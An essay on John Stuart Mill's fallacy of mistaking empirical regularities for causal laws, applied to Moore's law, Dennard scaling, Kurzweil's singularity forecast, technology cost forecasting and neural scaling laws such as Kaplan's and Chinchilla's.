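# Mistaking empirical laws for causal laws: Mill's fallacy and the extrapolation of AI trends

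## What mistake did Mill describe?

Someone mistakes an empirical law for a causal law when they notice a regularity, cannot say what produces it, and still rely on it as if it were a law of cause and effect. They usually then extend the regularity beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill named this error in *A System of Logic* (1843, quoted from the seventh edition of 1868). It matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because many of them extend a trend that nobody can fully explain. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

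Mill describes the error in Book V, on fallacies. People commit it when they place empirical laws "on the same footing of certainty as laws of cause and effect", and he thought it underlay "perhaps the greater number of bad inductions". Rosen (2006) observes in *The Philosophy of Error and Liberty of Thought* that the main commentators on Mill's logic have taken little or no notice of Book V.

In the chapter *Fallacies Of Generalization*, Mill reserves the word "fallacy" for errors that people commit on principle, because they have the wrong idea of how observation supports a general claim. Someone who knows the rules of induction but misapplies them once has only made a blunder. As Rosen points out, Mill also excludes slips such as adding up a sum wrongly. He treats bias as something that makes people prone to faulty inferences, not as a faulty inference itself. A forecaster therefore commits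 Mill's fallacy by believing that a long enough run of points is all a prediction needs, not by misreading the chart or merely hoping that the line will keep rising.

This mistake also differs from *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), which Mill takes up next. Someone who reasons post hoc names a cause. For example, people saw that England had restricted commerce and had become the leading industrial nation, and they concluded that the restrictions were responsible, though a hundred other circumstances could equally well have been the cause. Someone who mistakes an empirical law for a causal one need not name any cause.

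Mill pairs post hoc reasoning with an opposite mistake, which he calls false theory. A person making it starts from one cause that is present, or seems to be, deduces its effects, and forgets the other causes. Knowing a mechanism does not prevent this mistake. Mill repeats an account in which a fever at Leyden in 1699 killed two-thirds of the city's people, largely because a professor attributed the disease to an acid and prescribed accordingly.

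### Empirical, derivative and causal laws

Mill called a regularity an empirical law if people had found it by observation or experiment but could not yet explain it. For example, early astronomers in the East knew from long observation that eclipses return periodically. This was an empirical law until later astronomers explained it by the general laws of celestial motion. Mill's examples of regularities still unexplained in his own day include the local patterns of the tides and the fact that an alloy is harder than the metals in it.

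A causal law (Mill's "law of causation") states what a cause produces whenever it acts and nothing counteracts it. A derivative law follows from more basic laws, usually combined with a fact about how the causes happen to be arranged. Mill presumes that every empirical law is a derivative law whose derivation nobody has traced. If somebody traced it, he says, "we should also know what are its limits".

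The trouble comes from what Mill called collocation, the particular arrangement and proportions in which causes exist together. Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets travel round the sun in ellipses, show how much can depend on a collocation.

On Mill's account, two causes shape a planet's path, the sun's attraction and the original impulse that set the planet moving. Each follows its own law, but neither law determines how strong the impulse was relative to the attraction. That proportion is just a fact about the solar system. In modern notation, suppose a planet at distance *r* from the sun is moving at speed *v*, at right angles to the line that joins them. The shape of its path depends on how *v*² compares with 2*GM*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. If *v*² is less than 2*GM*/*r*, the path is an ellipse or a circle. If they are equal, the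 path is a parabola, and if *v*² is greater, it is a hyperbola. On a parabola or hyperbola, the planet leaves and never returns, so it has no orbital period. Kepler's rule connecting a planet's period with the size of its orbit then does not apply, even though the laws of gravity and inertia still hold.

So a regularity can fail while every causal law behind it still holds, and confidence in those laws is no reason to expect the proportions to stay the same. Mill argues that collocations follow no rule that anyone can find. He compares them to the bits of coloured glass in a kaleidoscope, which fall in no particular order but still make a beautiful pattern because of the laws of reflection. Regular effects are therefore poor evidence that the arrangement behind them is orderly, which weakens any argument for a trend that relies mainly on how smooth it looks.

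Mill also used a more everyday example, coal. As far as anyone had seen, coal beds rested only on certain kinds of strata. Mill thought we could not assume the same of the moon or another planet, even if there were coal there, because we have no assurance that deposits formed there in the same order. He ranked this kind of regularity low among empirical laws. The stages of a plant's life form a stronger one, because they are mainly successive effects of one common cause and do not depend on how several causes happened to be arranged.

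When a regularity has not been explained, Mill decides whether it is merely empirical or a basic law of nature by looking at the kind of evidence behind it. It is only an empirical law if its sole support comes from what he calls the Method of Agreement, which means collecting the cases in which something happens and noting what they have in common. The common features will include the cause, but also side effects of the cause and anything else that happened to be there each time. For example, day has always come before night but does not cause it. Both come from the earth's turning in the light of the sun.

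Mill then divides empirical laws into those that people know to be causal but cannot yet explain, and those that people do not know to be causal. The formation of water is an example of the first kind. Chemists of his day got water every time they ignited hydrogen and oxygen, so they knew that the gases produced it, though they could not see what the particles did in between. The order of the strata is an example of the second kind. Mill calls the weakness of an unexplained causal law "trifling" compared with that of a regularity not known to be causal. Only the latter is, strictly, "unfit to be relied on beyond the limits of time, place, and circumstance" of the observations, and it is generally what he means by "empirical law" without qualification.

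It is easy to confuse explaining a regularity with showing that changing one thing changes the other, and the division separates them. Whether anyone has shown the effect of a change matters more for deciding how far to trust the regularity.

### The "progressiveness of the species"

Mill's main example comes from theories of history, but he begins with a cruder mistake, the maxim "Whatsoever has never been, will never be." People in Aristotle's time used this reasoning to hold that society could not prosper without slavery. Mill's contemporaries held that women were necessarily inferior because they had supposedly not yet equalled men in intellect. Mill replies that if something has never happened, this proves only that the conditions for it have not yet occurred. He counts the maxim as the lowest kind of empirical law, and a closer look at history refutes it anyway, since societies have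 changed.

The more thoughtful writers of the age had noticed the change and concluded that mankind is in a state of necessary progress, and that we can infer the future terms of the series from the past ones. Mill much prefers this view, but he thinks all but the best minds who hold it commit "precisely the same *kind* of fallacy". In his view, the phrase "progressiveness of the species" only sums up what all the separate causes have produced together, and does not name a further cause.

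Each change in human affairs has its own causes, which combine in different proportions in every age and almost every country. The overall result may improve for a long time, but no separate force called progress drives the improvement, and it may stop when the mix of causes changes. Explaining the next century's improvement by the progress of the species treats a description of previous centuries as a cause. Mill gives the same verdict on the claim that population grows faster than subsistence and on the opposite claim. He allows both some value within limits that are "generally rather narrow".

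He also accepts that when observations form a graded series in which "something like a mathematical law" is visible, people may reasonably presume something about the terms beyond those observed. A record of absences has no gradations, so it doesn't justify such a presumption. Extrapolation, which means extending a fitted trend to values outside the range of the data, is therefore not a fallacy in itself. If one person extends a steady curve by a single step and another insists that the next value cannot occur because it never has, the first person has the better case on Mill's principles.

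Mill rejects the analogy between history and algebra. He says the French school of historians hoped to find the law of progress the way a mathematician finds the rule of an infinite series from its first few terms, and then to predict as many more terms as they pleased. But a series of observations results from whatever causes happen to be operating, whereas a mathematician defines an algebraic series by a rule.

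### How far a regularity reaches

Mill allows an empirical law to be extended only to what he calls adjacent cases, which are close enough in time, place and circumstances to the observed ones that the same unknown causes are probably still at work. He uses the sunrise as his example in the chapter *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases*.

People expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and they know the causes. The sun gives out light and the earth rotates, and both will continue unless something destroys or counteracts them. Nothing has noticeably done so in, say, five thousand years of observation. Anything that could prevent tomorrow's sunrise must have causes that already exist. A single cause that has been building up slowly would have to go from imperceptible to overwhelming effects in one day, and no cause in our experience behaves like that. If several causes have to combine,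 they must do so rarely, since they haven't in all that time. Mill concludes that the probability of tomorrow's sunrise is indistinguishable from certainty.

The argument is weaker at each step for a sunrise twenty thousand years from now. A cause too slow to notice over five thousand years could have a large effect over twenty thousand. A heavenly body that is now far away may have arrived. A rare combination of causes has many more chances to occur. Mill says such inferences grow weaker the further ahead one looks, until they are worth nothing, and this happens even here, where people know the causes.

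A person with five thousand years of sunrises on record and no astronomy could still expect one tomorrow, because the unbroken record is evidence that the unknown causes have lasted. But that person could not predict as far ahead as someone able to inspect the causes. Mill imagines a bedridden man who lives within hearing of Niagara Falls and has never seen them. The sound has never stopped, so the man may well suppose that it never will. Somebody who knows that the sound comes from water rushing over a barrier of rock, and that the rock is wearing away, can calculate the number of ages within which it will end. The man could not learn this by listening, and another ten years of it would only make him surer that the sound will never stop.

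Extending an empirical law to new places needs a stronger justification than extending it to later times. A cause that has lasted will continue until something stops it, but its presence in one place is no reason to expect it in another. Mill therefore asks for reason to think that the same cause, not just a similar one, is acting in the new place. For example, if astronomers discovered a new planet orbiting the sun, they could expect it to rotate like the others, because the rotation of all the planets probably has a common origin.

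Mill gives no figure for how far beyond the observed cases an empirical law can be extended. He treats one day as adjacent to a record of five thousand years and twenty thousand years as too far, and leaves everything in between to judgment. The sunrise is an easy case in one respect, because each day is much like the last. The next value of a growing quantity may be close in time but still require circumstances that nobody has tried. Mill's limits apply to circumstances as well as time, because people cannot foresee "without actual trial" what a new circumstance will do. A growth trend may therefore move beyond adjacent cases rather quickly.

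### Turning an empirical law into something firmer

Mill described two ways to show that a regularity is more than an empirical law. The first is the Method of Difference, which means changing one factor while holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the effect changes. If it does, the factor is at least part of the cause, whatever the mechanism. The second is deduction, or showing that the regularity follows from causes already understood, as astronomers did for eclipses. Unlike a single experiment, deduction shows which collocation the regularity depends on, and so where to look for its limits. The empirical law remains useful because the deduction has to match it.

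Neither experiment nor straight deduction works for history. Nobody can rerun a century with one thing changed, and Mill holds that the Method of Difference does not apply to society. Deduction fails because each generation acts on circumstances that earlier generations made. The chain of causes is very long, and a slight error at any step grows rapidly at every later one.

Mill's solution is to reverse the order of work, and he credits the French philosopher Auguste Comte with having seen the need for this. In this inverse deductive method, the historian first draws an empirical law from the record, then asks whether the laws of psychology and of the formation of character, acting in mankind's general circumstances, would lead us to expect it. If they would, the empirical law becomes a scientific one. Mill admits that this check can be weak. Few nations have reached a high stage of social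 progress, and fewer still on their own, so the historian has only a handful of instances. Often the historian can show only that what happened was possible, not that it was probable, but Mill accepts even that as a real verification.

### Popper's charge against Mill

A century after the *Logic*, the philosopher Karl Popper accused Mill of the same confusion that Mill had warned against. Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that there is no law of evolution for life or for human society, because each has developed only once. An account of that development is a single historical statement, whereas a law has to be tested on new instances. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints a passage in which Popper writes that watching one caterpillar grow, however carefully, will not help to predict that it will turn into a butterfly. He accepts that trends exist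 and that some can be explained, but a trend lasts only as long as certain initial conditions do. He says that "Mill and his fellow historicists" overlook this and believe in "absolute trends" that depend on no conditions.

This is hard to sustain as an account of Mill's logic. Mill says of the order in which states of society follow one another, however uniform it might prove, "It can only be an empirical law." He adds that until someone connects it with the laws of mind and character, nobody can rely on it for prediction "beyond, at most, strictly adjacent cases". Popper's initial conditions look very much like Mill's collocations, which Mill had insisted on for the planets, for coal, and for day and night. Popper also complains, more narrowly, that historicists who do try to reduce a trend to laws expect universal laws, such as those of psychology, to suffice on their own. But Mill, in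 the same passage, names "the general circumstances of the human race" alongside the psychological laws.

Popper's criticism is better grounded a page earlier, where he objects to Mill's phrase "a tendency towards a better and happier state". The phrase comes from a sentence in which Mill says he believes that human affairs generally tend to improve, and will continue to, apart from occasional and temporary exceptions. Mill does say that this is a theorem of social science, not part of its method. But he states no conditions under which the improvement would stop, and the inverse deductive method does not require him to look for any if showing that a development was possible is enough to verify it. Mill had the rule right, but he seems to have relaxed it for human improvement because he cared about that trend.

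Popper's remedy is to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. For example, Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper replies that one should hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population (in another passage reprinted by Farnam Street). This exercise has no natural end, because even someone who knows several of the conditions behind a trend can never be certain of having found them all, as Jordan (1963) remarks about such forecasts in *Philosophy and Ideology*.

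## What happened when Moore's law was treated as a law?

Moore's law began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict what the industry would be doing by 1975. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. A chip with too few components does not make full use of the manufacturing process, and one with too many is likely to contain a defect, so the cost per component is lowest somewhere in between. In 1965 the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

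Moore drew this line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he also checked that the result was possible. With the tolerances already in use, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and he knew of no physical barrier to making such chips without defects.

The extrapolation was fairly accurate. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) puts the most complex chip of 1975 at 32,000 components. That is half the forecast, but at one doubling a year, the industry was only a year late.

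By 1975 Moore expected the rate to fall, because he had worked out where the growth came from. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he calculated that chip area had grown about 20-fold since 1959, and that finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these give a factor of 640, but yearly doubling over the same period gives about 65,000, so something else had contributed a factor of about 100. Moore attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant removing wasted space between components. In the newest memory chip, a charge-coupled device, the components already lay side by side. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

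After ten years, the choice of rate makes a very large difference:

| Start in 1975 | Growth from 1975 to 1985 | Components in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | doubling every year | 67 million |
| 65,000 | doubling every two years | 2.1 million |
| 32,000 | larger chips and finer lines only, at their 1959–1975 rates | 1.8 million |

The first one-megabit memory chips came to market around 1985 and 1986. With one transistor and one capacitor per bit, they had about 2.1 million components. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had only 275,000 transistors, but Moore was forecasting the most complex chips, which were memories. Anyone who treated yearly doubling as a law would have been wrong by a factor of about 32.

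The last row of the table is the most instructive, because it leaves out the cause that was running out, keeps the two that were not, and comes close to the real figure. Moore's own 1975 forecast was slightly less accurate. He expected yearly doubling to continue for a few more years because he knew that Intel was preparing larger charge-coupled memories. "I knew too much", Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40*. Those chips never went on sale, since stray radiation from their packaging erased the stored bits, and the rate changed at once.

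### What kept the trend going

Between 1975 and 1995, finer lines continued to add density at almost exactly the old rate, and chips continued to grow at nearly the old rate. Sustaining this trend took rapidly growing spending and research. Moore recalled that a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years of 1995. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

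The forecast also became one of the causes of the trend. Moore writes that the industry did not analyse its own pace at first, but once companies recognised the pattern, they tried to continue it. They wrote it into a shared roadmap, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Each company then tried to get slightly ahead of the others, and the interval shortened to two years. Such efforts are a reason to expect a trend to last longer than its record alone would suggest, but only while the next step is physically possible and somebody can pay for it.

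Moore liked to show what happens when people forget those conditions. In 1975 he said that silicon wafers were growing about as fast as the chips cut from them and would probably continue to. A colleague extended the curve to a 57-inch wafer by 2000. When Moore told the story, the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches. In 1995 he extended the growth of semiconductor sales the same way and found that chips would make up a tenth of the world economy by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century.

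Moore also admitted that he had sometimes underestimated progress. As a young engineer he had argued that no usable chips would come from a wafer wider than three-quarters of an inch. In 1964 Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer. Moore thought this ridiculous, but the industry later achieved it. He and some other engineers also wrongly expected conventional optics to fail at line widths of one micrometre. Experts who knew the obstacles were still poor at predicting when progress would stop, except in the case where Moore could measure how much room was left.

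### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, shrinking transistors made them faster without making the chip hotter. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974, and engineers now call it Dennard scaling.

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of *k*, they can lower its voltage by the same factor. Its switching power is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is capacitance, *V* is voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second. When both dimensions and voltage are scaled this way, *C* falls by a factor of *k*, *V*² falls by *k*², and *f* can rise by *k*, so the power per transistor falls by *k*². Its area also falls by *k*², so the power per unit area stays the same. If *k* is 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors,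 runs 1.4 times faster and gives off no more heat.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold at which it turns on. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts in the threshold raises this leakage about tenfold. That figure depends on temperature but hardly at all on the transistor's size, so shrinking does not help. The insulating layers were also a problem because by the mid-2000s they were only a couple of molecules thick, and Moore describes current tunnelling straight through them.

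By the same formula, when the voltage stops falling, a transistor's power stays constant while its area shrinks by a factor of *k*², so halving the area doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers responded by holding the clock speed down. Intel's 80386 ran at 16 megahertz in 1985 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 240 times faster. Another 19 years at that rate would have produced a processor of about 900 gigahertz in 2023, but Intel's fastest desktop processor that year reached 6 gigahertz.

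The physics stayed the same, but leakage stopped being negligible compared with the other uses of power. This is a change in what Mill called a collocation.

Component counts, meanwhile, kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Doubling every two years from the 80386 gives about 204 billion transistors by 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor from that year, has 208 billion. The comparison is loose because Blackwell is a different kind of processor and Nvidia had to join two large pieces of silicon to make it. Still, someone looking at both curves in 2004 would have seen two long exponentials with largely the same causes, and could not have told from the curves which was about to stop.

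Growth in density has now slowed. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. By the company's figures, the process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area than the version of its 3-nanometre process introduced some two years earlier. Doubling every two years would require 100 per cent more. The cost per transistor, which was Moore's original subject, stopped falling sooner. Figures that Milind Shah of Google presented in 2023 show it roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. With a density gain of 15 per cent, a transistor made on the new process is cheaper only if the finished wafer costs less than 15 per cent more. Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 therefore depends on whether one means components per product, density or cost.

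### From chips to a law of progress

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil based a forecast of AI on a trend he expected to outlast the silicon chip. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that technology has advanced at least exponentially since it first appeared, as evolution did before it, because each stage produces more capable methods that help to create the next. On this view, chips are only the latest way to compute, after relays and vacuum tubes, and something else will replace them when they reach their limits. Kurzweil predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would bring about a "singularity" by 2045.

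A law about technology in general is hard to test, because its defender can choose which technologies to plot. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of choosing favourable examples and leaving out technologies that broke the pattern. His 2005 book included microprocessor clock speed among its exponential trends, although clock speed had just stopped growing.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in 2011 in *MIT Technology Review*. They objected that Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns are not physical laws but claims that past rates of progress will continue, and that either trend could stop. Their other objection, as summarized in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, was that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding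 of the brain, from duplicating brains in some way, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that reaching a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. They instead expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress, because each advance in understanding the brain reveals more that needs explaining.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that plenty of good scientific laws describe the overall result of many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very precisely. He added that software had improved too, and cited a planning problem that better algorithms had sped up by a factor of about 43,000 over 15 years, compared with about 1,000 from faster processors.

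Kurzweil is right that a regularity can be reliable without being a law of physics, but his comparison with gases works against him. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, and the derivation also shows when the simple gas law will fail, such as when the gas is cold and dense enough to liquefy. Kurzweil offers a plausible mechanism, feedback from better tools, but it does not determine how fast growth will be or when costs or physical limits will overcome it, so his law is still empirical. Allen and Greaves were right about that, but "it will hold until it stops" is equally true of a trend with one year left and one with fifty. Their complexity brake was itself an extrapolation from the progress of brain science up to then. It has also mattered less than they expected, because engineers have since built very capable systems by training large neural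 networks, without first obtaining a detailed theory of the brain.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the whole record of Moore's law depended on human researchers, whose brains run at a fixed speed. There is no reason to expect the same curve once machines do the research, and progress could speed up, because the machines would themselves run on the improving chips.

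A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a doubling of chip speed takes two years of research. If the researchers run on the new chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so in the model the speed becomes infinite within that time. No real process would do this, because factories take time to build and experiments take time to run however fast the researchers think, and Bloom's estimate implies that each doubling has needed more research than the last. The condition was never perfectly constant either. Mollick (2006) counts computer-aided design among the causes of rising chip density, so chips were already helping people to design chips. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the premise that the speed of the researchers affects the rate of progress. If that premise holds, the record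 does not support a forecast that replaces the researchers but keeps the rate fixed. How much AI has sped up AI research has to be measured.

### How well have extrapolations of technology done?

The best defence of extrapolation is that people have tested it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each past year, they forecast later costs from only the preceding few years of data. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs.

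Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. In the usual method of fitting a straight line, a bad year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk every shock is permanent, so the errors accumulate. The forecaster takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the past *m* years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error in *y* is

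*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from having estimated the rate wrongly, a mistake that the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. The formula measures how quickly a forecast weakens with distance, which Mill had left to judgment, but it assumes that the process itself does not change.

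For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, an average fall of about 10 per cent a year and a *K* of 0.15. Ten years ahead, the formula gives an expected squared error of 0.15² × (32/30) × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.31. The square root is 0.56, which corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 1.75. The actual squared errors across the 53 technologies were roughly twice what the formula predicts, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the typical error for solar to a factor of about 2.1. The central forecast is that a module will cost 37 per cent of its present price in ten years, with a typical range from 18 to 76 per cent. The range is wide but still useful, because all of it is below today's price.

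With the correction, forecast errors grew with the time horizon much as the model predicts. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates cost to the total number of units ever made, which seems closer to a cause than time does, on the idea that manufacturers learn by producing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, and Wright's law did best. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it only slightly outperforms a forecast from time alone, and that the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is because if total production grows exponentially and cost falls as a power of production, cost also falls exponentially with time. The two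 laws make different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes, so a record of steady growth does little to show which of them describes the cause.

Trend models have also done well against experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against real costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did. Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six technologies, probably because government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warned against concluding from so few technologies that models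 beat experts in general.

Someone who rejects a technology trend just because nobody can explain it will usually forecast less accurately than someone who extends it a few years with realistic error bars. Farmer and Lafond kept technologies whose trends broke partway through, so their forecast errors include the effect of ordinary breaks. But they removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude these, so the results probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it was.

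Pooled errors also cannot show whether a particular cause is about to run out. A smooth history makes *K* small and the forecast range narrow, even if the next step depends on lowering a voltage that engineers can no longer lower. The record is least useful for predicting what would happen if machines took over the research, because people were still doing the research in all 53 technologies.

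## Are neural scaling laws empirical or causal?

Researchers can rerun an AI model's training with one thing changed, which nobody could do with the history of solar panels. For example, they can train two models on the same data, one with twice as many parameters as the other, and compare them. Researchers fit a formula, called a neural scaling law, to many such runs. It relates a model's loss to its size, training data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training).

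Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent.

### The formula

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

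*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even if the model's size and data were unlimited, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. Researchers choose *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β so that the formula matches the runs as closely as possible.

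Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, it gives the following losses for two models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same training compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
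| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| *E* | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, but its additional data more than makes up for this. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives the condition α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028, so its balance of size and data is nearly optimal. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so it had far too little data for its size.

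### What the experiments establish

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In some runs they fixed the model sizes and varied the amount of data. In others they varied the model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Very small models had too little capacity and very large ones got too little data, so the size with the lowest loss for each budget lay in between.

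They then predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine levels, would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. To check, they trained Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. The results confirmed that a smaller model trained on more data was better, but they were a weaker test of the exact curve, because there were only two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales.

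Given these experiments, scaling laws belong among the regularities that Mill considered causal but unexplained. Changing model size while holding the data fixed applies his Method of Difference. Trends over time, such as growth in the number of components on a chip, lack this support because nobody can vary the year experimentally.

But the experiments only show that size and data affect the loss within the range tried, for a given architecture, kind of data and training recipe. They do not prove that the same curve continues outside that range. Holding the recipe fixed is also hard, because larger models often need different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Researchers have to retune these settings and can only try a limited number.

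The causal evidence is also weaker if model size and data always rise together. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, and α and β are equal, the formula reduces to *E* + (*A* + *B*/20^α)/*N*^α, and no number of such runs can separate *A* from *B*. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well formulas fitted to runs with one fixed ratio predict the loss at other ratios. The average R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for an older one.

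Different curves can also fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curves did. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

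The loss is less uncertain than these factors suggest, because it changes slowly with compute. With Besiroglu's constants, using ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and training data, removes only about a third of the loss above *E*. A 14-fold disagreement about compute therefore corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in that part of the loss.

### A fit that changed with its conditions

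Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020, two years before Hoffmann's paper. They found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They recommended spending additional compute mainly on larger models and training them on relatively little data.

In Kaplan's fit, the best model size grew as about the 0.73 power of compute, and in Hoffmann's as about the 0.5 power. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger by Kaplan's fit and 3.2 times by Hoffmann's. With a thousand times the compute, the figures are 155 and 32. By Hoffmann's fit, developers had been wasting compute by building ever larger models without adding data. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on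 about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for lowering it, whatever the length of the run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and found that this was not essential. They traced the gap to three other causes:

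- how Kaplan's team had accounted for the computing cost of the model's last layer;
- the length of the warm-up, the early part of training in which the learning rate rises;
- optimizer settings that needed adjusting for each model size.

When they corrected these, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, assumed that Hoffmann's formula was right and used it to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Like Kaplan, they left embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers, out of the parameter count. A power law fitted to the simulated models had an exponent close to 0.73.

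The two explanations overlap, because the embeddings and the last layer both make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. As a small model grows, the parameters that Kaplan counted therefore grow faster than the total. Kaplan's exponent was what Mill called a derivative law, since it followed from a more general curve, the small size of the models and the way Kaplan counted parameters. It failed for larger models even though they learned in the same way. This was not apparent from Kaplan's data, although some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

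Hoffmann's own formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu's team recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. The experiments were sound, but Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

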